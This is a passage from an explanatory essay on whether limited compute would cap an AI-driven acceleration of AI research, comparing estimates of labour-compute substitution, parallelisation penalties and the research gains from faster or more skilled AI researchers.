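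After a ban, the human company would return to its old number of chips per person and so avoid the worst of SlowCorp's problem, but a year of AI research would have changed its methods. The programs for launching and tracking experiments might be built for thousands of researchers who can read the results at once. Projects might depend on more checking than 4,000 people can do. The staff would need to simplify the tools and abandon some projects, and they would work more slowly in the first months than later. Measurement of the slowdown factor should wait until they have reorganised, because the early losses from the handover would exaggerate how much the AIs had been adding.

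Over time, σ may also rise. In the first weeks, a company short of researchers has few ways to substitute chips for them. Given a couple of years, it can automate routine searches with ordinary programs, as people already do, without breaking the ban. Compute would then substitute more easily for labour, and in the example with C = 100 the slowdown would shrink from 97 towards the Cobb-Douglas figure of 50.

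The reader could remove the mismatch by imagining a SlowCorp that had always been short of labour, but could not then form any intuition about how fast such a company would be. The comparison aids intuition only when SlowCorp is a crippled version of a company we know, and in that case part of its slowness is misleading.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's case for growing everything together

Ege Erdil sets out the sceptic's position in detail in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). Erdil, who worked at Epoch AI before co-founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, argues that AI software research needs experimental compute and data as well as thinking. If cognitive effort grew by many orders of magnitude while compute and data barely changed, he expects that compute and data would probably start to limit progress and that any runaway acceleration would not last. He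 also says that most important software innovations seem to need experimental compute to discover and to work only at large scale.

Erdil does not claim to have proved this. In April 2025 he described his arguments against a software-only explosion as "not very strong", and said that if they failed, such an explosion would be about as likely as not. He put the chance at about 10% that, at some point in the following decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the world's stock of compute no more than doubled. This is close to a forecast of the speed-up factor, and a 10% chance of a factor of ten or more is far lower than Greenblatt's best guess of twenty would suggest. The two numbers are not directly comparable, though, because Erdil's also includes the possibility that AIs don't automate the research at all within the decade. He expects automating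 it to be about as hard as automating remote work in general.

In a joint interview with Patel, Besiroglu gave several reasons to think that compute matters a great deal. Ordinary software has become roughly 30% more efficient each year, improving about as fast as hardware. AI software improved at a similar rate until the deep-learning era, when its progress accelerated at about the same time as the growth in compute did. New algorithms and architectures tend to come from laboratories with many chips. Several of the major advances also made better use of chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, lets a computer do more of its work in parallel, and FlashAttention carries out one of the transformer's main operations more efficiently.

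Patel replied that two things can rise together without one causing the other. He pointed out that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind when DeepMind had much more compute. Erdil answered that this fits his view, because when two inputs are complementary, a shortage of either can hold back progress. A company with many chips and poor priorities can therefore lose to one with fewer chips and better researchers. He compared this to an army, which gains from excellent leadership but will not get far with 100 soldiers.

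Erdil's answer is right, within limits, but it also weakens the support from Besiroglu's list. If a shortage of good researchers can hold back a company with plenty of chips, then we can't infer from the rise of compute and software progress together whether researchers or compute are scarcer at the leading companies now, and the third step of the argument depends on which is scarcer.

Erdil and Besiroglu do expect AI to bring explosive growth eventually, but they think it will come from automating much of the economy, which would increase the supply of chips and data as well as thinking. These views are consistent under the σ = 0.5 formula, where raising labour 2,500-fold on its own doubles the speed of progress, while raising labour and compute 50-fold each makes progress 50 times as fast.

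### What if everyone were slower?

In an online discussion of Erdil's essay, one commenter tried to use this view against him by imagining a civilisation in which the smartest person is only as clever as today's median person and everyone's brain runs fifty times slower. The commenter argued that technology would surely advance much more slowly there, so by symmetry, AIs that were much cleverer and fifty times faster than people should make many fields advance much faster. The commenter suspected that Erdil would avoid this conclusion by denying that technology would advance much more slowly in the imagined civilisation.

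A second commenter doubted that Erdil would make such a strange claim. If the speed of human thought does not affect the rate of technological progress, it is hard to see what does, other than the passage of time. The first commenter answered that physical limits and compute could set the pace. The second replied that the supply of compute would fall within a couple of years, because the people who design and manufacture chips would be slower too. Erdil expects very fast growth once AI automates human work broadly, so he presumably also expects growth to slow if people think more slowly.

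The production function supports the second commenter. In the σ = 0.5 formula, cutting both labour and compute 50-fold makes progress 50 times slower, and raising both 50-fold makes it 50 times faster. The same holds for any σ, as long as doubling both inputs doubles progress. Erdil can therefore accept both the slowdown and the speed-up without conceding anything about a software-only explosion.

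To test his view, we have to slow down only the people who do AI research and keep the supply of chips the same, as the second commenter proposed. The asymmetry is then possible again, and we again have to explain why our own researchers happen to be close to the point where more speed stops helping.

The second commenter suggested Erdil might answer that working in parallel is nearly as good as working fast. Companies whose researchers were fifty times slower would then hire a hundred times as many and be little worse off, so the number of researchers would always adjust to the number of chips. The commenter was not convinced, because such hiring would enormously increase spending on staff relative to chips. It would then be an odd coincidence that companies in our world spend roughly equal amounts on each, as the commenter believed they do. The two commenters eventually agreed that guessing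 at Erdil's answers was not very productive.

His own answer to Patel was that people lack good intuitions here because nobody has run the experiment. Patel had mentioned a survey in which Kokotajlo asked AI researchers how much their progress would slow with a thirtieth of their compute. As Patel recalled, they said they would make about a third of their usual progress. Erdil objected that a single researcher who loses compute still benefits from discoveries by others who keep theirs, so the survey does not show what would happen if the whole industry had a thirtieth of its compute.

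The survey answer still helps show how much the ceiling on the speed-up depends on the balance between staff and chips. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, a thirtieth of the compute would make progress 15.5 times slower. To get the threefold slowdown that the researchers reported, we have to lower the weight on compute from 50% to about 7%, which raises the ceiling from 2 to 14.5 with no change in σ. If Erdil is right that researchers underestimate how much they rely on other people's compute, the true weight is higher and the ceiling is lower.

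Besiroglu told Patel that direct evidence would have to come from cases where one input grows enormously and the other does not. Companies rarely do this because it is inefficient. He knew of laboratories with several teams working on pre-training, the main stage of building a language model. These laboratories give each team different amounts of compute and different numbers of staff, but as far as he knew, none had published the results. He would like to see those results, though he thought even these differences would be too small to settle the question.

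## Does more research labour speed progress when compute is fixed?

Without the experiment Besiroglu wants, we can look at what AI companies have bought. Over the past decade, computation has become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a company can easily substitute chips for people, it should have shifted its budget towards chips, but if it needs the two in fixed proportions, its ratio of chips to people should have stayed the same.

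In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu use this idea to estimate σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They find that labour and compute can replace each other easily if research needs computation of any kind, but hardly at all if it needs near-frontier experiments.

### Estimating σ from prices

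If a company balances its spending on staff and chips well, the constant-elasticity formula leads to the equation

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the cost of an employee and r is the price of a unit of computation. If computation becomes ten times cheaper relative to staff, compute per employee rises about threefold when σ is 0.5, tenfold when it is 1 and a hundredfold when it is 2.

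The data are rough. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and 11 are for DeepMind. The staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database, and include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu took wages from financial statements where they could, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. They used the rental price of the chips each company probably had as the price of compute. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

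With these data, the equation gives a σ of 2.58, and the whole range within the statistical margin of error is above 1. At 2.58, with equal weights on the two inputs, the 2,500-fold increase in labour from the earlier examples would make progress about 820 times as fast with no extra chips.

That figure is unreliable. Chips became cheaper over the decade while compute per employee rose, so anything else that changed over the same years can distort the estimate. For example, AI companies were learning that larger models work better, which gave them a reason to buy chips at almost any price. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the growth of training runs explains much of the variation in their data.

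They repeated the estimate in several ways:

| Version | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local pay used to predict company wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, but one figure in the middle column is 0.89, and compute eventually caps progress when that figure is below 1. At 0.89, the same 2,500-fold increase in labour would make progress about 21 times as fast instead of 820 times, so a different way of calculating chip prices changes the predicted speed-up by a factor of about 40. The estimate is also close enough to 1 that the Cobb-Douglas form, which gives a fiftyfold speed-up, would fit about as well.

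### Why counting experiments reverses the result

The right-hand column comes from a second version of the equation, in which the useful input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. That number is its research compute divided by the compute of its largest training runs, multiplied by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. This version also needs a term for the size of the training runs, and its main estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, more researchers would add nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grew.

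The same purchases can lead to both answers, as a hypothetical example shows. Over ten years, a company keeps the same number of staff while compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. It buys 400 times as much research compute, and its largest training run also grows 400-fold.

If we count compute, its price fell tenfold and the company bought 400 times as much per employee. This very strong response to price gives a σ of 2.6. If we instead count near-frontier experiments, each one now costs 40 times as much, because it needs 400 times as much compute at a tenth of the price. The company still buys as many experiments per employee as before, so it presumably has no substitute for them, and σ is zero.

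In both cases, the company's spending on chips has risen 40-fold relative to its spending on staff. The cases differ in whether we think the thing it was buying became cheaper or more expensive.

A further weakness of the second estimate is that research compute is always a third of training compute in these data, so the number of near-frontier experiments per company never changes. The second equation therefore mostly tests whether companies had fewer staff when chips were cheap relative to wages, after allowing for the size of their training runs. They did not, but this is weak evidence that researchers cannot make up for a shortage of large experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that the constant ratio could make this estimate badly wrong.

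They also point out that adding the size of training runs changes σ, which should not happen if the first equation is correct. But this doesn't count against the first equation, because the figures for research compute come from the figures for training compute, so the added term would explain much of the variation whichever equation was right.

Later estimates also put the ratio of experimental to training compute in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, which would make the ratio nine to one. An error that stayed the same every year would not affect σ, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the error was constant. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call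 the findings on substitution inconclusive.

The prospect of an intelligence explosion depends heavily on which version is right. Whitfill and Wu assume that AIs can replace human researchers perfectly and that better software lets a company run more of them on the same chips. If σ is above 1, the growing workforce can keep accelerating progress, provided that discoveries don't become harder too quickly. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if discoveries made later ones so much easier that even a fixed human staff would keep getting faster, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

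### Do small experiments predict large ones?

The number of large experiments matters because small ones can mislead. A change that helps a small model may make a large one worse. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told Patel in an interview that teams test an idea at several sizes and look for a trend, but never know whether the trend will hold at the next size. They therefore have to keep doing some very large runs. One participant in the discussion of Greenblatt and Lifland's post guessed that companies typically test a new method with at least a hundredth of the final run's compute before relying on it.

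We can apply that guess to the company in the timeline. Suppose its largest training run uses 2 million chips for three months, or half a million chip-years. An experiment with a hundredth of that compute uses 5,000 chip-years, so the company's remaining 7.5 million chip-years are enough for 1,500 such experiments a year, fewer than one for every two of its human researchers. AIs doing 2,500 times as much work could still run only 1,500. More efficient software would not raise that number either, because the largest runs would still use as many chips.

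Compute is a hard limit, though, only if experiments lose value quickly as they shrink. Suppose researchers learn a fifth as much from an experiment a tenth of the size. Ten of these would use the same compute as one large experiment and teach them twice as much in total, so a company with enough researchers to run all ten would gain by doing so. Splitting up the compute stops helping only when researchers learn a tenth as much or less from an experiment a tenth of the size.

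Greenblatt finds such a steep loss somewhat implausible. Another participant in the discussion argued that it has already happened for some of the most important advances, such as training models on human feedback, giving them tools and teaching them to reason through problems. Researchers might not have discovered any of these methods with models the size of GPT-2, however many they trained, because models that small are too weak to show whether the methods work.

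Counting large experiments also makes the history of the field easier to explain. With σ at 0.5, the 10 million-fold growth in compute since 2012 led to unbelievable conclusions about what limited research then or what limits it now. But the same participant guessed that the number of near-frontier experiments had stayed about the same or fallen slightly, while labour grew perhaps tenfold after the parallelisation penalty. If experiments and labour were in balance in 2012 and σ is about 0.7, an extra 1% of labour would still speed progress by about 0.3%. Companies would also need ever more chips just to keep the number of large experiments constant, which fits their growing chip budgets.

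Better researchers might still get more from the same chips, even if σ is zero. Suppose people need to run an experiment at 1/100 the size of the largest run to learn something that AIs can learn at 1/1,000. The AIs could then run ten times as many useful experiments, and if experiments were what limited people, a ban would slow progress tenfold. Whitfill and Wu exclude this possibility by assuming that skill at extrapolating from small experiments stays fixed. That may be reasonable for AIs that match human researchers, but it is a strong assumption for AIs that surpass all of them.

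Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed for related reasons. Researchers may learn little about much larger models from low-compute experiments, but they can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research could improve the methods for doing so.

### Aiming at smaller models

A company that can't run many large experiments could also optimise for smaller training runs. Greenblatt suggests that AutomatedCorp could optimise its software for a run of about 10²⁵ calculations, perhaps a thousandth of the largest run its compute would allow. Each experiment near that scale would need about a thousandth as much compute as one near the largest scale, so the company could run about a thousand times as many.

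He estimates the company would give up the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress. At twenty times the human pace, it would make up for that in less than three months. The participant who had defended the near-frontier view agreed that the strategy was plausible. It would work best if the smaller models could become useful themselves, or if the methods developed for them also worked for larger ones.

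After a ban, the human company could also lower its target, but it would not have enough staff to design and study a thousand times as many experiments. AIs benefit more than people from being able to lower the target, so this option makes a large slowdown more likely.

Greenblatt's other reply is that methods developed on small models carry over to larger ones. If only experiments near today's frontier mattered, almost everything researchers learned from the much smaller models of the past would now be useless. Yet companies still use the transformer, which dates from 2017. The sceptic can accept that old methods are still useful and still doubt that small experiments are enough to find new ones.

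### Gains that grow with compute

One analysis estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where that gain came from. They took a small modern transformer, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

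They also compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the compute used for notable models in 2023, and estimate that switching from the LSTM to an early transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text reduced it by another factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. Together with smaller improvements, the total reduction is a factor of 3,360. Measured in doublings, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of that total.

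Someone who trained only small models may have seen as little as 20-fold progress over the same period. Much of what looks like software progress may therefore have come from using known methods with more and more compute.

If that is right, the human company's starting speed of 2 doublings a year is too high for a company with a fixed number of chips, because it was estimated from years when compute was growing fast. AIs with fixed compute would also lose the progress that came from that growth. The slowdown factor could stay the same even if both groups made progress more slowly than the timeline suggests.

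Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of this dependence. In their formula, a model's capability is its training compute multiplied by either its software level or its training compute, whichever is lower. Once software has caught up with compute, only a larger training run can improve the models. Without one, neither a company of superhuman AIs nor a company of people could make further progress.

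The evidence does not show that real research is close to that extreme. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns), which is tiny by current standards. Their figure of 352 depends on a trend continuing far beyond the sizes they tested. When they make the difference between the trends 25% larger or smaller, most of the total still comes from the two changes that depend on scale, but a better-tuned LSTM could narrow that difference. The study also stops at 2023, so it leaves out most of the recent work on reasoning.

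Some of the results suggest that small experiments can show which methods are better. The transformer was already about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at small sizes, so researchers did not need a huge training run to see that it was better. The improvements made to the transformer after 2017 brought roughly the same gain at every size tested. But Gundlach and colleagues tested methods that had survived, not ideas that looked good in small models and failed in large ones. They also point out that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better, and researchers limited to small experiments would discard those methods.

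Extra research labour might get around the limit on compute by improving training data. Gundlach and colleagues leave data improvements out of their total because the estimates are so uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They expect filtering existing text to give a one-time boost, but they think AI systems could help design new practice tasks for training later models. If so, extra labour could improve models with less reliance on large experiments.

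### What if companies had less compute?

In May 2025, in a discussion of export controls on chips, Greenblatt estimated how much algorithmic progress would slow if AI companies had a fifth of their current compute. He expected it to be about 2 times slower with the same human researchers, and about 3.5 times slower if AIs did all the research.

For human researchers, he used the Cobb-Douglas form with an exponent of 0.5 on compute, so cutting compute to a fifth makes progress 2.2 times slower. A survey for *AI 2027* implies an exponent of about 0.43, which makes it 2 times slower. The cut slows AI researchers more because they run on chips too, so a fifth of the chips means a fifth of the copies as well as a fifth of the experiments. With a parallelisation exponent of 0.5, the two effects together slow progress by a factor of 5 to the power of 0.75, or about 3.3. He rounded this up because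 he expects experiments to matter more once thinking is plentiful, and because fewer chips might also make each AI slower.

Greenblatt assumes that labour also has an exponent of 0.5. After his penalties for large workforces, AutomatedCorp has 160 times as much effective labour as NormalCorp. On his assumption, that would make it about 13 times as fast, before counting the higher quality of its researchers. This is roughly in line with his best guess of 20 times.

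A sceptic can accept the first estimate and still reject this conclusion. If σ is 0.5 and compute has a weight of 25%, cutting compute to a fifth also halves the speed of progress, but no amount of extra labour can make progress more than 4 times as fast. The two formulas give the same result for a fivefold cut in compute and very different results for a 2,500-fold increase in labour, so even a perfect measurement of the cut's effect would not show which formula is right. Greenblatt's figures are also informed guesses, not measurements.

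### What has AI labour added so far?

Companies have been adding AI labour to human research for some time, and the biggest changes are in coding. Chan and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic's own figures, AI systems' share of the company's approved code rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's figure that each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

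People's own estimates of how much more they get done are lower. In a survey published in May 2026 by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, though Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high. In 2025, an influential study of experienced open-source developers found that AI made them less productive.

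The amount of code can rise a lot while productivity rises only modestly, because writing code is only part of an engineer's job. If coding had taken half of an engineer's time and now went eight times as fast, the whole job would go only about 1.8 times as fast. The extra code may also be less useful than the earlier code.

None of these figures isolates what AI labour adds to software progress. The total stock of AI chips was growing more than threefold a year, so much of the improvement in a company's models in 2026 may have come from its hardware. Anthropic's figure of 26% for automated work could rise even at a company whose progress had not sped up.

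Full automation may speed up progress more than the gains from partial automation suggest. By Amdahl's law, if AIs did 90% of the work instantly, progress could be at most ten times as fast. Automating the remaining 10% would remove that limit.

It may also overstate the effect, because companies start with the tasks that suit AIs best. In company tests that Cunningham and colleagues summarise, recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but solved few of the complex debugging problems. The models' advantage is greatest where a program can check the answer quickly. Some of those tasks also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs a model already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, even a perfect programmer can only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one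 part of the software until the other parts limit overall progress.

The evidence on judgement matters more for the thought experiment, because better choices get more out of a fixed number of experiments. Anthropic has compared its models' research decisions with those of its human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and the comparison doesn't measure how much faster research would go if AIs made every decision. But it suggests that AI labour is beginning to contribute judgement as well as speed.

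### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues use some of these figures to estimate whether AI progress could now keep accelerating without more staff or training compute from outside. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. By their estimates, doubling research effort roughly doubles training efficiency, which adds about 4.5 points to the score. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so each point must raise effort by roughly 15%.

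Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. If staff are now 4 times as productive, as Anthropic's survey suggests, their productivity has risen by an average of about 9% per point. With METR's figures of 1.4 to 2 times, the rise would be only 2% to 4% per point. All of these percentages may overstate the gain in research effort, because they measure only the gain in people's work, and research effort also depends on compute.

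But an average can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The same quantity can also be estimated from spending. Older research by Epoch AI implies that one extra point on the index is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of an AI. The effect on total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. At 30%, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AIs to reach the threshold, while at 15% it would barely reach it even if it spent the whole budget that way.

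Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on that share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by coding AIs had grown 100-fold in six months, but the share could still be small if it started very small. Full automation would presumably raise the share a great deal, so today's weak feedback is a poor guide to feedback under full automation.

AIs could speed up progress a lot even if the feedback loop is weak. In the timeline, AIs raise progress from 2 doublings a year to 10 as soon as they take over the research. The feedback loop matters for the later rise from 10 to 16. If the loop were too weak to sustain that rise, progress could still stay well above the human pace for some time, and a ban would cause a large slowdown.

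### Measuring substitution directly

Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare the teams' progress. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice as much of both.

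The survey would be cheap, but doubling the number of researchers is too small a change to reveal much about σ. With equal weights, it would make progress 1.41 times as fast under Cobb-Douglas and 1.33 times as fast with σ at 0.5, and no manager can guess accurately enough to distinguish the two. With 100 times as much labour, progress would be 10 times as fast under Cobb-Douglas and about twice as fast with σ at 0.5, a difference that an experiment could detect. Companies can't hire 100 times as many people for one team, but they may be able to give it 100 times as many hours of AI work.

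A company could also test the ban on a small scale by taking AI tools away from some teams and leaving their chips unchanged. Once those teams had adjusted, the difference between their progress and that of the other teams would give an estimate of the slowdown factor for present-day AIs. The teams without AI tools would have to work without seeing the others' discoveries. Otherwise they could borrow improvements found by AIs, and the test would underestimate the slowdown.

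## How much slower are human teams than AI teams?

Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind, so researchers estimate the gap between human and AI teams by dividing it into parts and judging how much each contributes. AI teams could differ from human ones in size, serial speed, quality of work and coordination. The main example here is again Greenblatt and Lifland's pair of companies, one with 4,000 people and the other with 200,000 AIs, each working at fifty times human speed.

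### More researchers

If one programmer needs a hundred days to write a program, a hundred programmers won't finish it in a day. They have to divide up the work, explain it to one another, wait for each other's parts and join the parts together, and some of them will repeat what a colleague has already done. The parallelisation penalty measures this loss. Economists usually write it as an exponent on the number of workers, N:

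effective labour = Nᵖ

If p is 1, there is no penalty, and if p is 0, extra workers add nothing. Doubling the staff provides 1.62 times the labour when p is 0.7 and 1.23 times when p is 0.3.

Greenblatt and Lifland's staff numbers, described earlier, imply an exponent of about 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 researchers and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. If the exponent stayed at 0.7, the fifty-fold increase from 4,000 to 200,000 would multiply effective labour by about 15 instead of 3.2. Over the whole range, the number of researchers rises 250-fold and effective labour rises tenfold, equivalent to a constant exponent of about 0.42.

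That is close to Greenblatt's lowest exponent, 0.4, which he believes comes from studies of software engineering. At 0.4, fifty times as many workers provide about 4.8 times the labour (50 to the power of 0.4), which is why he equated that increase in workers with a fivefold increase in speed. Getting fifty times the labour from numbers alone would take more than 17,000 times as many workers, or about 70 million AIs.

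The effect on progress is smaller still, because research also needs compute. In the Cobb-Douglas form with an exponent of 0.5 on labour, 4.8 times the labour makes progress 2.2 times as fast, and 3.2 times the labour makes it 1.8 times as fast. So if the AIs' only advantage were their greater number, replacing them with 4,000 people would roughly halve the pace.

Even a low exponent may overstate how much extra workers help, since it implies that a company could reach any speed by adding enough of them. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. However many engineers worked on it, they would have to find, make and test possible improvements, probably several times over, which would take longer than ten minutes.

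Trammell therefore proposes a ceiling on how much research effort a company can use, set by its methods for dividing, coordinating and recombining work. He calls these methods parallelisation technology and cites Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an example. If the ceiling for our company is 20,000 AIs, the other 180,000 add nothing, and having more researchers raises effective labour 1.6-fold instead of 3.2-fold.

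Under Cobb-Douglas, this ceiling would reduce the slowdown factor by only about 30%, because numbers contributed little to it anyway. The ceiling could matter much more later in an intelligence explosion, since in most models the growing population of AI researchers keeps progress accelerating. Trammell's model gives the same result if parallelisation technology improves as fast as that population grows. If it improves more slowly, the explosion may be slower, or progress may settle at a higher but steady rate. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than this ceiling has, but says hardly anyone has studied the question. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and a fixed amount of time, to find the point at which additional agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

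### Do companies act as if they need more people?

Companies' hiring suggests that extra people add little. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Patel raised this objection with Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027* together. If headcount were so valuable, he said, Google DeepMind would move the smartest people at Google onto its main training teams, and OpenAI would hire every Harvard mathematics PhD and spend six months teaching them AI research. Instead, the core teams stay small. He recalled the saying that one Napoleon was worth 40,000 soldiers, but added that ten Napoleons were not worth 400,000.

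Kokotajlo conceded that adding more researchers brings diminishing returns. Alexander replied that the intelligence explosion also depends on faster thinking, and Kokotajlo added research taste as another factor.

This answer is good but incomplete. Hiring decisions show what a company expects to gain from one more newcomer who thinks at human speed, and no company has ever been able to hire someone who thinks fifty times faster. Companies do seem to treat good researchers as scarce. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the supplement that explains the estimates in *AI 2027*, cites differences in researchers' salaries as evidence that the best are worth far more than the median. Patel's evidence could reflect that scarcity, but a company would also keep its teams small if it had too few chips for more people to use, and faster AIs would face the same shortage.

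### Faster researchers

Working faster avoids the parallelisation penalty, because the work doesn't have to be shared out or explained to anyone. A researcher who works fifty times as fast does a year's work in about a week, but nothing around the researcher speeds up.

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay by Gwern, explores this using a sealed room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. A year passes inside for every day outside, so the occupants work 365 times as fast as everyone else, but they can't send messages or receive supplies until the door opens. If a laptop breaks or a vital part is missing, they may wait most of a year for a replacement. They could also spend months on a bad idea because no outsiders can criticise it. Programmers who went in for a day could come out with a year's worth of code, but their colleagues would still have to review it, test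 it and deliver it to customers at the normal pace. Amdahl's law applies here too, and Gwern concludes that such rooms would change the world very little.

Gwern then argues that a human mind copied onto a computer and run at the same speed would avoid most of these problems. It could stay in contact with the outside world, although it would experience a one-second wait for a web page as more than six minutes. It could switch to another task while it waited, or slow itself down. It would not age, and it could use the world's existing power plants and libraries. Fast AI researchers would have the same advantages, but they would still have to wait for their experiments.

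How much this matters depends on the experiment. Suppose researchers have to prepare an experiment, run it and study the result before they can design the next one. With invented but plausible times, AIs at fifty times human speed would get through such a sequence faster by these factors:

| Experiment | Time on the chips | People's work | AIs' work | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test | 1 day | 4 days | 2 hours | 4.6 |
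| Medium-sized experiment | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 7 hours | 2.0 |
| Full training run | 90 days | 30 days | 14 hours | 1.3 |

Infinitely fast AIs would do hardly any better, with speed-ups of 5, 2 and 1.33. So after a ban, small tests would slow down by the largest factor and full training runs by the smallest.

AIs could also try to shorten the runs. In one version of the simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), the company uses some of its software improvements to train models faster instead of making them more capable, and the results barely change. However, as Trammell points out, some calculations in any experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but finishing that sequence of calculations sooner takes better technology, such as faster chips.

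The table covers a single line of research, but a company pursues many at once. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiment. If the chips are always busy, faster researchers can make better use of the time on them but can't run more experiments of the same size.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how much AIs could gain in this way if they did all the coding while people still chose the experiments. They suppose that coding would go about 100 times as fast, and estimate that software progress would go only about 5 times as fast. The largest gain comes from concentrating on the best project. Today, a team that normally has a fifth of the chips might go only 1.5 times as fast if it had all of them, because the chips would often sit idle while the team wrote code. With almost instant coding, it could go nearly five times as fast. They think this flexibility would speed up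 research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Using smaller experiments would contribute another factor of 1.2 to 2, and so would catching bugs early and stopping failed runs. More elaborate experiments would add a little more. They multiply these guesses, reduce the result to allow for blind spots that copies of one AI might share, and get 5.8, which they round down to 5.

Patel asked Kokotajlo how soon the AI of 2025 would have arrived if companies had had such coders in 2017. Kokotajlo used the same figure, guessing that algorithms would have improved about 5 times as fast. The supply of chips would still have grown at its usual rate, so AI as a whole would have progressed about 2.5 times as fast, making eight years of progress take a little over three.

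Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate the value of speed differently for AIs that also choose the experiments. A researcher who works 30 times as fast with the same chips has a thirtieth as much compute for each hour they work. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would reduce progress per working hour to 22% of normal, so 30 times as many working hours would produce about 7 times the progress.

The 22% is based on very little evidence. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their usual pace with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, since they expect research at the leading companies to depend more on compute, and then extended the trend to a thirtieth of the compute. Without that adjustment, their method would make the same increase in speed equivalent to about 14 instead of 7.

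### Better researchers

Taste gets more out of each experiment, so it remains useful when compute is scarce. In the survey of eight researchers described earlier, the median guess was that replacing median employees with top ones would produce a roughly sixfold gain. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute a factor of 3.25 to choosing better experiments. Because companies already have some top employees, they count only part of the gain and estimate that raising everyone to the top level would speed up progress 2.5-fold.

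They expect much larger gains beyond the human range. Their forecast includes a "superintelligent AI researcher", whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median, measured in doublings of skill. Two more steps of 3.25 would multiply progress by about 10.6, which is close to the rise in their estimates from 25 times human progress for AIs that match the best people to 250 times for superintelligent AI researchers. They think better experiment selection alone could eventually multiply progress by 1,000 or more beyond the best humans, because they see no sign that returns to skill fall sharply at the top of the human range.

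Researchers disagree about how much AIs could outperform human researchers. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. One thought that many people are already excellent at selecting experiments, and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can become. Another suggested that a few experiments produce most of the value, so researchers with better judgement could run a much larger share of them. A third possibility was that AIs could read the entire research literature, which no person can do.

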